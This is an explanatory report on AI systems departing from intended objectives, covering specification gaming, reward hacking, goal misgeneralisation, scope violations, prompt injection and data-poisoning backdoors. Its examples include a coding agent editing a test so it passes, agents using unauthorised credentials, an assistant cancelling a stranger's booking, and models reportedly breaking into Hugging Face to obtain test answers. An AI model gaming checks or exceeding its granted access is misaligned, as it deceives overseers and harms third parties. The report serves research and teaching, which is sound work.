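# AI systems that depart from their set objectives: what experiments show, and how attackers can exploit it

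## What does it mean for an AI system to depart from its programming?

An AI system departs from its objective when it competently does something other than what its designers or users wanted, or does what they wanted by means nobody authorised. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have collected cases for years. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, had gathered around 60, many of them from games and simulated robots. The same sort of behaviour has since occurred on working computer networks. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue*, compare this to a genie that grants a wish exactly as worded.

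A system that deviates from its objectives is not necessarily easier to attack. An agent may cheat on its task in a way that no attacker could use, and an attacker may break into a system whose AI components are working as intended. Evidence that a system deviates is therefore not enough to show that attackers can exploit the deviation.

### A learned system and its objective

A conventional program follows written instructions, so a fault can in principle be traced to the line of code that causes it. For a learned system, designers write an objective, which measures how well the system is doing, and a training procedure, which adjusts the system's millions or billions of internal numbers until its behaviour scores well on that measure. Nobody writes the behaviour itself, so a fault in it has no corresponding line of code, and the designers have to test the system to find out how it behaves.

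In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and learns to favor actions that earn high rewards. Its policy is the rule it learns for choosing an action based on what it observes. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it.

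A language model is a system that learns to continue text by training on a very large collection of text. Fine-tuning is a further, smaller round of training that adapts a trained model to some purpose. Developers now fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning on subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer.

An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as moves in a game or commands on a computer. Agents built on language models run in a loop, which the computer scientist Newport describes in *Has AI Gone Rogue?* A surrounding program, the harness, prompts the model for an action, carries it out, then writes a new prompt that reports the result and requests the next action. The model keeps no memory between prompts, so each one has to contain everything relevant that came before. The user's instruction,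 the files the agent has opened and the results of its commands therefore all reach the model as text in one long document, which matters a good deal for security.

"Objective" can mean two things. The specified objective is the reward, score or instruction that the designers wrote down. The intended goal is what they wanted, which the specified objective may only partly capture. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy optimises the reward that the designer implemented rather than what the designer intended. Dharna and colleagues describe a robot whose designers want a clean house with everything in its place. If they reward it for reducing visible clutter, it can earn the reward by pushing things under the table.

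Designers find it hard to write down exactly what they want. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm whose designers wanted a red block on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's underside. The agent flipped the red block over. To rule that out, the reward would also have to require that the red block's top face be above its bottom face, and that the bottom face line up with the top of the blue block. Krakovna and colleagues also count the training environment as part of the specification, along with assumptions that never occurred to the designer. In *When AIs Start Hacking*, Schneier (2021) goes further and argues that any goal people specify is incomplete, because nobody lists every exception and condition.

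### The kinds of deviation

In a hypothetical case, a company gives a coding agent access to a software project and tells it to make a failing automatic test pass. The test is a short program that runs another program and checks the result. The specified objective is a passing test, but the intended goal is a program that works, with the test as evidence that it does.

Suppose the agent opens the test file and changes the expected answer to whatever the broken program produces, so that the test passes. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the specified objective without doing what the designers meant it to measure. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) uses a working definition with two conditions: the developers or users did not intend the action, and the action scores highly on the evaluation. Skalse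 and colleagues give a more formal definition, in which a reward function is hackable if optimising it can lower the true reward. Editing the test fits because it raises the specified score but leaves the fault in the project and removes a check that used to reveal it.

Krakovna and colleagues observe that designers commonly assume an agent's actions cannot affect its specification. Here the specification is in a file that the agent can write to. Locking the file would only partly help, because the agent could instead write code that recognises the test's specific input and returns the expected answer.

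Some researchers use "specification gaming" for cases where an agent satisfies the letter of an objective against its intent, and reserve "reward hacking" for exploiting the reward signal or the machinery of evaluation, such as the program that runs the tests. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) makes this distinction. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that people also differ on whether "reward hacking" covers only what happens during training or any exploitation of an evaluation, whenever it occurs. The broader sense is more useful for agents already at work, which usually receive no reward, only an instruction and perhaps a check, which they can game. Gaming a check doesn't require code. In one setting that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built, a customer-service assistant could offer its rating link to contented customers and withhold it from angry ones.

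Goal misgeneralisation is a different failure, because the training reward was correct. Suppose the developers rewarded the coding agent for real repairs, but in every training exercise the newest change to the project had caused the fault, so undoing that change always repaired the program. In the company's project, the fault is two years old. The agent still undoes yesterday's change, and does so competently, which throws away a colleague's good work. "Undo the newest change" is a proxy goal because it coincided with the intended goal in training but differed from it elsewhere.

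Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define goal misgeneralization as a failure in which a model in a new situation has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour fits some other goal instead. They treat a model as capable of a task if a little further tuning would make it do the task well, a definition they call provisional. If an agent met an unfamiliar programming language and produced gibberish, its behaviour would not fit any other goal, so this would be an ordinary failure of capability. The distinction matters in practice because an agent that gets stuck does little harm compared with one that efficiently does the wrong thing. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), even a small difference between the intended and the learned objective can affect many later steps in a long series of actions before anyone detects it.

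An AI system can depart from its programming without wanting to. Shah and colleagues' definition requires only that observers can view the behaviour as carrying out some task well, whether or not the model represents a goal internally.

In a scope violation, an agent carries out its task by using systems, credentials or people that the task did not authorise it to use. For example, a coding agent repairing a program needs a database for which it has no password. It finds a colleague's credential in a settings file, uses it, and then fixes the program properly. The company gets the working program it wanted, but through access it never granted. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* describes an Australian man who asked his assistant to move him up the waitlist for a gym class. The assistant cancelled a stranger's booking.

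An outsider can also cause a deviation. Prompt injection means placing instructions in material that an agent reads, so that the agent serves the attacker instead of its user. For example, an attacker adds a line to one of the project's files telling AI agents to send the project's passwords elsewhere, and the coding agent reads the file while working and obeys. The loop that Newport describes makes this possible because the agent receives the company's instruction and the attacker's line as the same kind of text.

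Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker plants examples in the data a model learns from and so changes what it learns. One possible result is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A coding agent with a backdoor might work well for months, then insert a weakness into the program when a certain phrase appears in a file. Slides by Vassilev, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also separate attacks at training time from attacks on a model in use. According to the OECD's summary, the institute's taxonomy, NIST (2025), classifies attackers by what they seek to violate, by their access and by their knowledge of the learning process.

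| Kind of deviation | What the coding agent does | Does the test pass? | Does the program work? | The outsider's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Edits the test | Yes | No | None |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Undoes the newest change, a habit that worked in training | No | No | None |
| Scope violation | Uses a colleague's credential | Yes | Yes | None |
| Prompt injection | Obeys a line hidden in a file | Either | Either | Writes the line |
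| Backdoor, through data poisoning | Inserts a weakness when the trigger appears | Yes | It seems to | Plants the training examples |

A manager who looked only at the test result would catch the misplaced habit and perhaps nothing else. Checking for bad instructions would not catch much more. Schneier and Raghavan point out that when an agent takes a sound request too literally, there is nothing to filter, because "the instructions were fine". Prompt injection does involve a hostile instruction that a defender can look for, though it may be hard to find. A single run can also involve more than one kind of departure, as when an agent uses a borrowed credential to reach the answers to its own test.

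### Two senses of "hacking"

The word "hacking" can refer both to AI systems departing from their objectives and to attackers exploiting them, but with different meanings. In *The Coming AI Hackers*, Schneier uses it broadly for anything a system allows that follows the rules but subverts their purpose, in a way the system's creators neither intended nor anticipated. Tax avoidance is one example. The narrower, more familiar meaning is breaking into a computer.

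Reward hacking is hacking in Schneier's broad sense. The coding agent doesn't break into anything when it edits the test, since the company gave it access to the file. Using the colleague's credential does give it access without permission, but doesn't game a score. So a statement that a model "hacks" in a tenth of its runs could refer to cheating on tasks or to unauthorized access, which call for different responses. The break-in at Hugging Face attracted so much attention partly because the models did both, entering another company's computers in order to do well on a test.

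### From deviation to exposure

A system's attack surface is the set of points where an outsider can influence or enter it. An agent's attack surface is wide because outsiders can influence it through what it reads. The business chatbot Vassilev sketches is connected to outside applications, documents, databases and the web. A coding agent can also change files and run commands.

An agent's deviation can create a security risk in four ways. First, an attacker can exploit a predictable error. Anyone who learns that the coding agent undoes the newest change whenever a test fails could supply a failing test just after a security fix, causing the agent to remove the fix. Second, an attacker can redirect the agent while it works, as the hidden line did. Third, an attacker can plant the deviation in advance through the training data. Fourth, the agent can create vulnerabilities without an attacker's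 involvement, as when the colleague's password ends up in a log that many people can read, or the edited test lets a fault reach customers and somebody finds it a year later.

In prompt injection and data poisoning, the attack causes the deviation. These cases prove that the system is vulnerable, but not that its own tendency to deviate made it so. The stronger claim, that deviation makes a system easier to attack, rests on errors that attackers can predict and openings that the deviation leaves behind. It is plausible that an agent whose training rewarded working around limits would also be easier for an outsider to redirect, but that would need separate evidence.

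### Whether "deviation" is the right word

Several specialists object to saying that such a system departs from its programming, because they think it did what its makers rewarded it for. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, says of the Hugging Face break-in in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*. Oli Buckley of Loughborough University, quoted in Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face*, compares the models to a dog told to fetch a ball while the garden gate is open. The nearest ball is in the park, so the dog goes there. Krakovna and colleagues give a technical argument for the same view. They say an agent that finds a loophole is a good sign for developers of learning algorithms, because it shows that the algorithm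 can achieve its objective. They place the fault in the specification.

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, says in the same Scientific American article that breaking into another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to complete the task. Like Woodward, he does not think the models developed malicious goals, so their disagreement is mainly about what the task included. The models deviated from it if it included limits that any sensible person would assume, but not if it was only the written score.

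This report takes the second view and uses "deviation" to mean behaviour that departs from the intended goal. The term also covers cases to which the objection does not apply. An agent that obeys an instruction a stranger wrote in a file is not doing what its user asked. Under goal misgeneralisation, an agent can keep pursuing a proxy goal that training rewarded even as its reward falls, as one of Shah and colleagues' agents did.

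Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that crediting models with autonomy or intent is convenient for the company, which can then escape responsibility for poor engineering. Her concern is fair, and it is a reason to use a word like "deviate", which implies neither. A bridge that sways more than its engineers intended deviates from its design, and the engineers are still responsible for it.

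The definition can be hard to apply, because people leave much of what they intend unwritten. Krakovna and colleagues concede that there is no objective way to separate an unwelcome surprise from a welcome one, such as the move by the Go program AlphaGo that startled human experts and helped it beat Lee Sedol. Most of the cases that matter for security are clear, but some are ambiguous. Even in the invented example, a good programmer would change the failing test if it checked for a feature that the company dropped last year.

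## Why does training produce a goal that nobody set?

Training pushes a system towards whatever scores well in the training cases, which can differ from what the designers intended. The score may be slightly wrong. It may also be right, but with training cases so alike that a different goal scores almost as well. Or the system may happen to take an unauthorised step that raises its score, and learn to repeat it. Researchers have proved results about wrong scores and narrow training cases, but these results depend heavily on their assumptions. The argument about unauthorised steps is less formal and follows from how the standard learning algorithms work.

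### A slightly wrong objective

Goodhart's law is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote on monetary policy in 1975, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces the modern wording to Keith Hoskin in 1996. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites the example of universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look selective and rise in the ratings.

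Skalse and colleagues turn the adage into a definition. Take an environment and a set of policies that an agent might learn there. Write J₁(π) for the true value of a policy π, meaning the total reward it earns on average if the reward captures exactly what the designers want. Write J₂(π) for its value under the proxy, the reward they actually wrote down. The two reward functions are a hackable pair if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

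J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from π′ to π then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, the instruction is incomplete but harmless, because a plan that cleans more of the rewarded rooms than another plan never cleans fewer rooms in total. If the owner rewards only the attic, the pair becomes hackable. Cleaning the attic alone then scores 1 on the proxy and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, even though those two rooms are worth 2 to the owner. Leaving rooms out of the reward is safe here only if their combined value is no greater than the value of each room left in.

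Proxies that are safe for fixed plans can be hacked once the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else, which earns 0.5 on both the owner's measure and the proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom. If it instead cleaned the attic 40% of the time and the kitchen always, the owner's measure would rise to 1.4, but the proxy would fall to 0.4. A robot trained to raise the proxy would therefore choose the first plan, which is worse for the owner.

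Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. Their first theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, rewards that depend only on the current state and action, and a set of policies that contains an open set (roughly, some policy together with every small adjustment to its action probabilities). Under those conditions, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same value or the two rank all the policies identically.

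The reason is geometric. A policy's value is the sum, over all states and actions, of how often the policy takes that action in that state times the reward for doing so. Each reward function therefore defines a direction in the space of possible behaviour along which value increases. Unless two reward functions define the same direction, some small change in behaviour raises value under one and lowers it under the other. An open set of policies has room for that change because it contains all sufficiently small changes to any policy in it. The same conflict arises among policies that already score well on the proxy, because they also contain an open set.

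The result reverses for a finite set of policies, such as the robot's eight fixed plans. Skalse and colleagues show that for any reward function, there is another that ranks the policies differently and is still unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, namely that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) must not all lie on one line. If they do, any reward function that ranks the policies at all must rank them in one order or its exact reverse, so two such functions cannot differ harmlessly.

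How much this implies for real systems is debatable. A language model has far fewer adjustable numbers than there are possible texts, so the policies it can represent do not fill an open set, and the first theorem does not strictly cover it. Skalse and colleagues also concede that their definition is very demanding. Two rewards count as hackable if they rank a single pair of policies in opposite orders, even if no training run would ever come across that pair. For example, a dishwashing agent's reward would rank solving climate change too low, but this hardly matters because the agent is unlikely to do that while learning to wash dishes. Hackable rewards also do not always lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

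*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a definition closer to practice. It counts a reward as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that some existing base policy visits. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the definition, the proxy is hackable if the policy that scores best on it earns less true reward than the base policy. The definition therefore covers what designers usually want to know, which is whether optimisation leaves them worse off than when they started.

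Even with a perfect reward, an agent can still go wrong if it plans with a world model, a learned simulation of how its surroundings respond to actions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that, on large sets of policies, an imperfect simulation will almost unavoidably rank some worse policy above a better one. The agent can then settle on a plan that works only in the simulation. Even for a finite set of policies, there is no general guarantee that a harmless imperfection exists.

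### How much optimisation a proxy can bear

Gao and colleagues measured how the true reward changes during optimisation. Developers often train language models against a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) in place of people and called its score the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels, then optimised language models against them and tracked how the gold reward changed.

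They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In both cases they tracked how far the resulting answers had moved from the original model's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With d for its square root, the gold reward R followed

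R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The gold reward rises, peaks and falls, although the proxy score goes on rising. For best-of-n the curve is a parabola with its peak at d = α/2β. At twice that distance the fitted gold reward is back to zero, so all the gain has gone, and any further optimisation leaves the answers worse than the untrained choice. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at n = 60,000, where it still held.

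Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to answers moving outside the range the reward model was trained on. Suppose longer answers were always better in the training data. The reward model would learn to score length highly, and optimisation would then produce answers far longer than any in that data, at lengths where the rule no longer holds. Noise in the proxy cannot easily explain the fall. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, some answers would score highly by luck, so the gold reward would rise less than the proxy score, but it would still rise.

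Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their curves turned down more slowly. Using a larger language model did not make the problem worse, since the gold reward peaked at almost the same distance with 6 billion parameters as with 1.2 billion. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, but in these runs it only had the same effect as stopping earlier and did not improve the gold reward at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their settings.

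The models came from the GPT-3 series, and Gao and colleagues judged them too weak to actively manipulate the proxy. They warned that the curves might not hold for systems that can. The gold reward is itself a model, so the experiment leaves out any gap between what people choose and what they intend.

Later work found the same shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods that train on preferences directly, with no separate reward model to exploit. Over-optimisation still occurred, and the reinforcement-learning formula still fitted the results, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the gold reward.

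*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how much a developer can gain from a given amount of preference data. In theory, the attainable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. When data are the limiting factor, squaring the number of comparisons raises the gain by only about 41%. K should grow in step with log M to make full use of the data without risking over-optimisation. The experiments tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With noiseless labels, the formula accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward. A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well for the smallest proxy, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the square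 root specifically. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training one, so the result is untested in full reinforcement learning.

### A correct objective with too few telling cases

The coding agent that learned to undo the newest change already had a correct reward, so improving the reward would not have helped. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) analyses this kind of failure using a mouse that looks for cheese in mazes, where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. The true goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the corner.

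A maze is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal, going to the corner, is also best for the true goal. Training on such mazes can't penalize going to the corner. A maze is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short of the best true score by more than a chosen amount C. In a proxy-distinguishing shift, the share of distinguishing mazes rises from α in training to β in deployment. The shift is dangerous when α is near zero and β is near one.

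Standard reinforcement learning maximises the average score over the training mazes. Since real training never finds the exact best policy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it may stop at any policy whose average score is within a tolerance ε of the best. Their first theorem applies to scores between 0 and 1. If α is no larger than ε, training may stop at a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly and, after deployment, falls short of the best true score by more than βC. This can happen because even total failure in the distinguishing mazes lowers the average training score by at most α, which is within the tolerance.

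The second theorem concerns regret, which is the best score possible in a maze minus the score the policy gets there. Training now minimises regret on the mix of mazes where regret is largest, instead of maximising the average score. Any policy within ε of the optimum for this objective is also within ε of the best true score after deployment, whatever the shift. A policy that can see which maze it is in can act optimally in each, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero, and a policy within ε of that optimum has a worst-case regret of at most ε. Deployment is one of the possible mixes, so regret there is also at most ε.

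Suppose that the cheese is in the corner in 990 of 1,000 training mazes, that reaching it scores 1 and missing it scores 0, and that time does not matter. An agent that always goes to the corner averages 0.990, while one that always finds the cheese averages 1.000. If the training run has a tolerance of 0.01, both scores count as equally good. But if the cheese is then placed at random among 100 cells, the corner agent averages only 0.01, leaving aside any cheese it happens to cross on the way.

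| Agent | Training average | Largest regret in any maze | Average after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the corner | 0.990 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Always finds the cheese | 1.000 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Looks for the cheese, gets lost on 2% of attempts | 0.980 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The clumsy agent in the last row has learned the right goal and would be nearly perfect in deployment. But the corner agent, which ignores the cheese, has a higher average score in training, 0.990 to 0.980, so training on average score favors it. Comparing the agents by their largest regret correctly ranks the clumsy agent above the corner agent.

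The corner agent has a regret of 0 in each of the 990 ordinary mazes and 1 in each of the ten odd ones, so its average regret over all 1,000 is 0.01. Suppose a program chooses the training mazes to make regret as large as possible. If it draws a share w of them from the odd ten, the corner agent's average regret is w, so the program chooses w = 1 and trains the agent only on odd mazes. Going to the corner now earns no reward. As the agent learns to reach the cheese in these mazes, its regret falls, and the program has to search for another weakness.

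The theorem's guarantee covers only the mazes that the adversary can choose. With just the original 1,000 mazes, an agent could memorise the corner and the ten other places and have no regret, then fail when the cheese appears somewhere new. The guarantee extends to all 100 cells only if the adversary can put the cheese in any of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also state that they assume developers can train in distinguishing situations once they identify them, and that the reward there reliably favours the true goal. The second assumption is strong, because designers are most likely to have written the reward badly for rare situations. The first theorem also shows only that a misgeneralising policy is possible, not how likely training is to find it.

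Their own experiments suggest that the possibility is real. In the corner mazes, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of the training mazes were the odd kind, while the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%, the share in the calculation above. These methods must estimate regret, which requires some idea of the best achievable score. In a harder task with keys and chests, one of them estimated regret badly and did worse than ordinary training.

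When training rewards several goals equally, the one a system picks up depends on what its network and algorithm learn most readily. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) expect an agent to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy relies on simpler features or brings rewards more often. They compare this to evolution, which selects for descendants but produced people who care more about food and love. An agent also needs varied training to pursue the wrong goal competently. Otherwise it memorises moves and fails harmlessly elsewhere. Varying the walls and obstacles makes the agent competent but doesn't correct its goal if the cheese never moves.

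### Reinforcement of shortcuts

Policy-gradient methods, the most common family of reinforcement learning for these systems, make an action more probable when its outcome is better than expected. In its simplest form, the update after an action a in a situation s is

new θ = old θ + η · A · ∇ log π(a | s).

θ is the network's internal numbers, and η is a small step size. A, the advantage, is how much better the outcome was than expected. The last term is the direction of change in θ that makes the action more probable. Gao, Langosco, Abdel Sadek and their colleagues all used a refinement of this method called proximal policy optimisation. The formula has no term for whether anyone authorised the action, so authorisation can affect the update only through the reward.

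Suppose the coding agent receives a reward of 1 whenever the test passes. Its attempts to fix the code succeed 40% of the time, and editing the test always works. If a single adjustable number determines p, the probability that the agent edits the test, the average push towards editing is proportional to p(1 − p) × 0.6, where 0.6 is the difference in expected reward. At p = 0 there is no push, because the agent never tries the shortcut and so is never rewarded for it. At p = 0.01 the push is about 0.006, and at p = 0.5 it is 0.15, about 25 times as strong. A shortcut can therefore stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly. This is one possible reason for the sudden collapses of true reward that Skalse and colleagues describe in earlier experiments.

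The difference in reward between editing and honest repair matters as much as the frequency. If honest repairs always worked, the difference would be zero. On an impossible task, honest attempts are never rewarded, so the difference is as large as it can be, and every reward the agent receives reinforces some kind of cheating.

In long tasks, the reward often arrives only at the end, and the update then applies to every step. If an agent searches for passwords, finds none, and then repairs the program properly, the update makes the search slightly more probable along with the repair. Over many runs, the updates to useless steps should cancel out, because those steps are as common in failures as in successes. But if searching helps even occasionally, training reinforces it overall, so the agent can acquire a general tendency to look for access even if most of its searches in training found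 nothing.

This overlaps with the problem of a faulty objective, since a reward given only for authorised means would not reinforce the shortcut. The fault in the reward turns into behaviour through the update, so developers who see no cheating early in training cannot conclude that there will be none later. This is an argument from principle, so it shows the direction of the pressure but not its size in any real system.

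### Goals or habits

It is natural to describe the corner agent as having the goal of reaching the corner. Whether that description is more than a convenience is disputed. Langosco and colleagues offer a test, which builds on earlier work by Orseau and colleagues and compares two explanations of an agent's path through its environment, written τ. On the agent explanation, the path comes from something that pursues a reward function R. On the device explanation, it comes from a fixed rule d that maps situations to actions without aiming at anything. Each explanation covers many possibilities, weighted by how plausible they were beforehand:

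p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over reward functions, and p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over devices.

By their definition, a policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its paths there. This means that the policy does badly by the intended measure, but assuming it pursues some goal predicts its behaviour better than assuming it follows a fixed rule.

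The definition was tested on a small grid with a movable target. When a path led competently to the target's old position, the calculated probability that it came from an agent was 0.9999. For a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when its starting point changed, the probability was 0.07. The test therefore separated the two failures as it should, in a world simple enough to list every possible goal.

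Langosco and colleagues admit that the method of classifying systems as agents or devices would be hard to use elsewhere. Nobody knows how to assign sensible prior weights to all the goals a large system might have, and the sums quickly become too large to compute. They also find the two categories somewhat restrictive, since a group of interacting systems fits neither well. The dependence on prior weights seems the most serious limit. The rule "go up and left whenever the way is clear" has no aim, but in many mazes it produces the same path as wanting to reach the top-left corner. Someone who gives such simple rules a high prior weight will more often classify the corner agent as a device.

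The rival reading is that training has left the system with a set of habits. One of Langosco and colleagues' own results fits this reading rather well. Their agents had two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how promising a situation is. In a platform game called CoinRun, the critic rated positions beside the end wall highest, but the actor carried on through the wall when the experimenters made it permeable. If the agent had one goal, it is hard to say whether it was to reach the wall or to keep moving past it. Langosco and colleagues do not claim that their agents search internally for ways to reach a goal.

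If something blocks the usual route, a system that pursues the corner should find another, even one it never used in training, while a system with a habit should repeat its old moves or get stuck. The difference affects how much harm to expect, because a habit does damage only where its old moves happen to be harmful.

It may hardly matter to an attacker whether the mouse goes to the corner from habit or in pursuit of a goal, since a trap there works either way. Designers have more reason to care, because blocking one route will stop a habit but may only divert a system that pursues a goal. Behaviour in a few mazes is weak evidence for deciding which explanation is right, so "proxy goal" is safest as a description of what a system reliably brings about.

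## What have experiments with small trained agents shown, and how have opponents exploited them?

Researchers first demonstrated faulty rewards and wrongly learned goals in video games and simulated worlds, where they can run an agent thousands of times and change one thing at a time. Others trained opponents to beat such agents. The strongest of these attacks exploit gaps in an agent's skill, not a wrongly learned goal. They are therefore weaker evidence than they may seem for the claim that departing from its objective makes a system easier to attack.

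### A boat race without a finish

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known experiment with a faulty reward, which used the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. OpenAI rewarded its agent with the game's score, assuming that a high score would mean a good race.

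The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap to arrive just after they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but on average it scored 20% more than human players. A better learning algorithm would not have helped, because circling earned more of the specified reward than finishing the course normally could.

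DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward for steps on the way to a goal. Such rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are potential-based. A potential-based reward assigns a number Φ to every situation and gives the agent γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from situation s to situation s′, where γ is at most 1 and discounts later rewards. With γ = 1, the rewards around any closed loop add up to zero. If Φ measured the boat's progress along the course, the boat would gain points for moving forward and lose them for moving back, so laps of the lagoon would earn nothing.

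### Coins, corners and keys

Langosco and colleagues showed that agents could also go wrong even when the reward was correct. They altered games from Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games with computer-generated levels. Their agents saw only the pixels on the screen and trained on 100,000 levels.

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, beside a wall. When the experimenters moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

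It is slightly unclear how completely the agent ignored the coin. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that cannot see the coin would still hit it by accident. Their agent hit the coin somewhat more often than that, which suggests that the coin had a little influence. But when Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm, their agent earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or not.

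Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the agents much better at pursuing it, and more randomisation helped further. In Shah and colleagues' version, agents could find coins anywhere after training on levels where the coin's position varied only within the last fifth.

Variety in training was less effective in a maze game. A mouse trained with cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then retrained it with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. The mouse kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large, probably because this still usually brought it close to the cheese.

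In a second maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line in a random place. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line instead, so the agent could match either the colour or the shape. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether this counts as an error depends on what the designers wanted, since the training reward gave the agent no reason to favour either colour or shape.

The third game involved keys and chests. The agent earned a reward for opening a chest, which used up a key, but nothing for collecting keys. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen,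 which only showed how many it was carrying.

### An agent that follows the wrong leader

The experimenters designed the coin, maze and key games to produce a wrong goal, but Shah and colleagues also describe a case that nobody designed. It involved an agent that another team had built to learn by watching others. In a simulated three-dimensional world, the agent had to visit five coloured spheres in an order that changed each time. It received a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, a partner bot sometimes visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the order if it disappeared.

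Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert", which always went to a wrong sphere. The agent followed it around the obstacles and collected repeated penalties, scoring far below an agent that moved at random. It received its past reward as an input, so it had the information it needed to stop following. Training had never rewarded the act of following, although it included a side task of predicting where the partner was.

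To compare this with an ordinary breakdown, Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view upside down. The agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which usually earned a total of 0 or 1. Following the anti-expert earned a large negative total because the agent could still navigate well.

An agent's own actions can also change its situation enough to expose a wrong goal. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent on a grid earned a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it. It could pick up shields that destroyed monsters. Agents trained in 25-step games almost always had monsters around, so collecting shields was useful. In 200-step games, these agents often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained in 100-step games had experienced the period after the monsters were gone, and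 behaved almost exactly like agents trained in 200-step games.

A tree-cutting agent that learned continuously had a similar problem. Trees grew back faster when more were standing. While the agent was clumsy, cutting faster always earned more reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to cut less. When the experimenters set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees died out and the agent could not recover.

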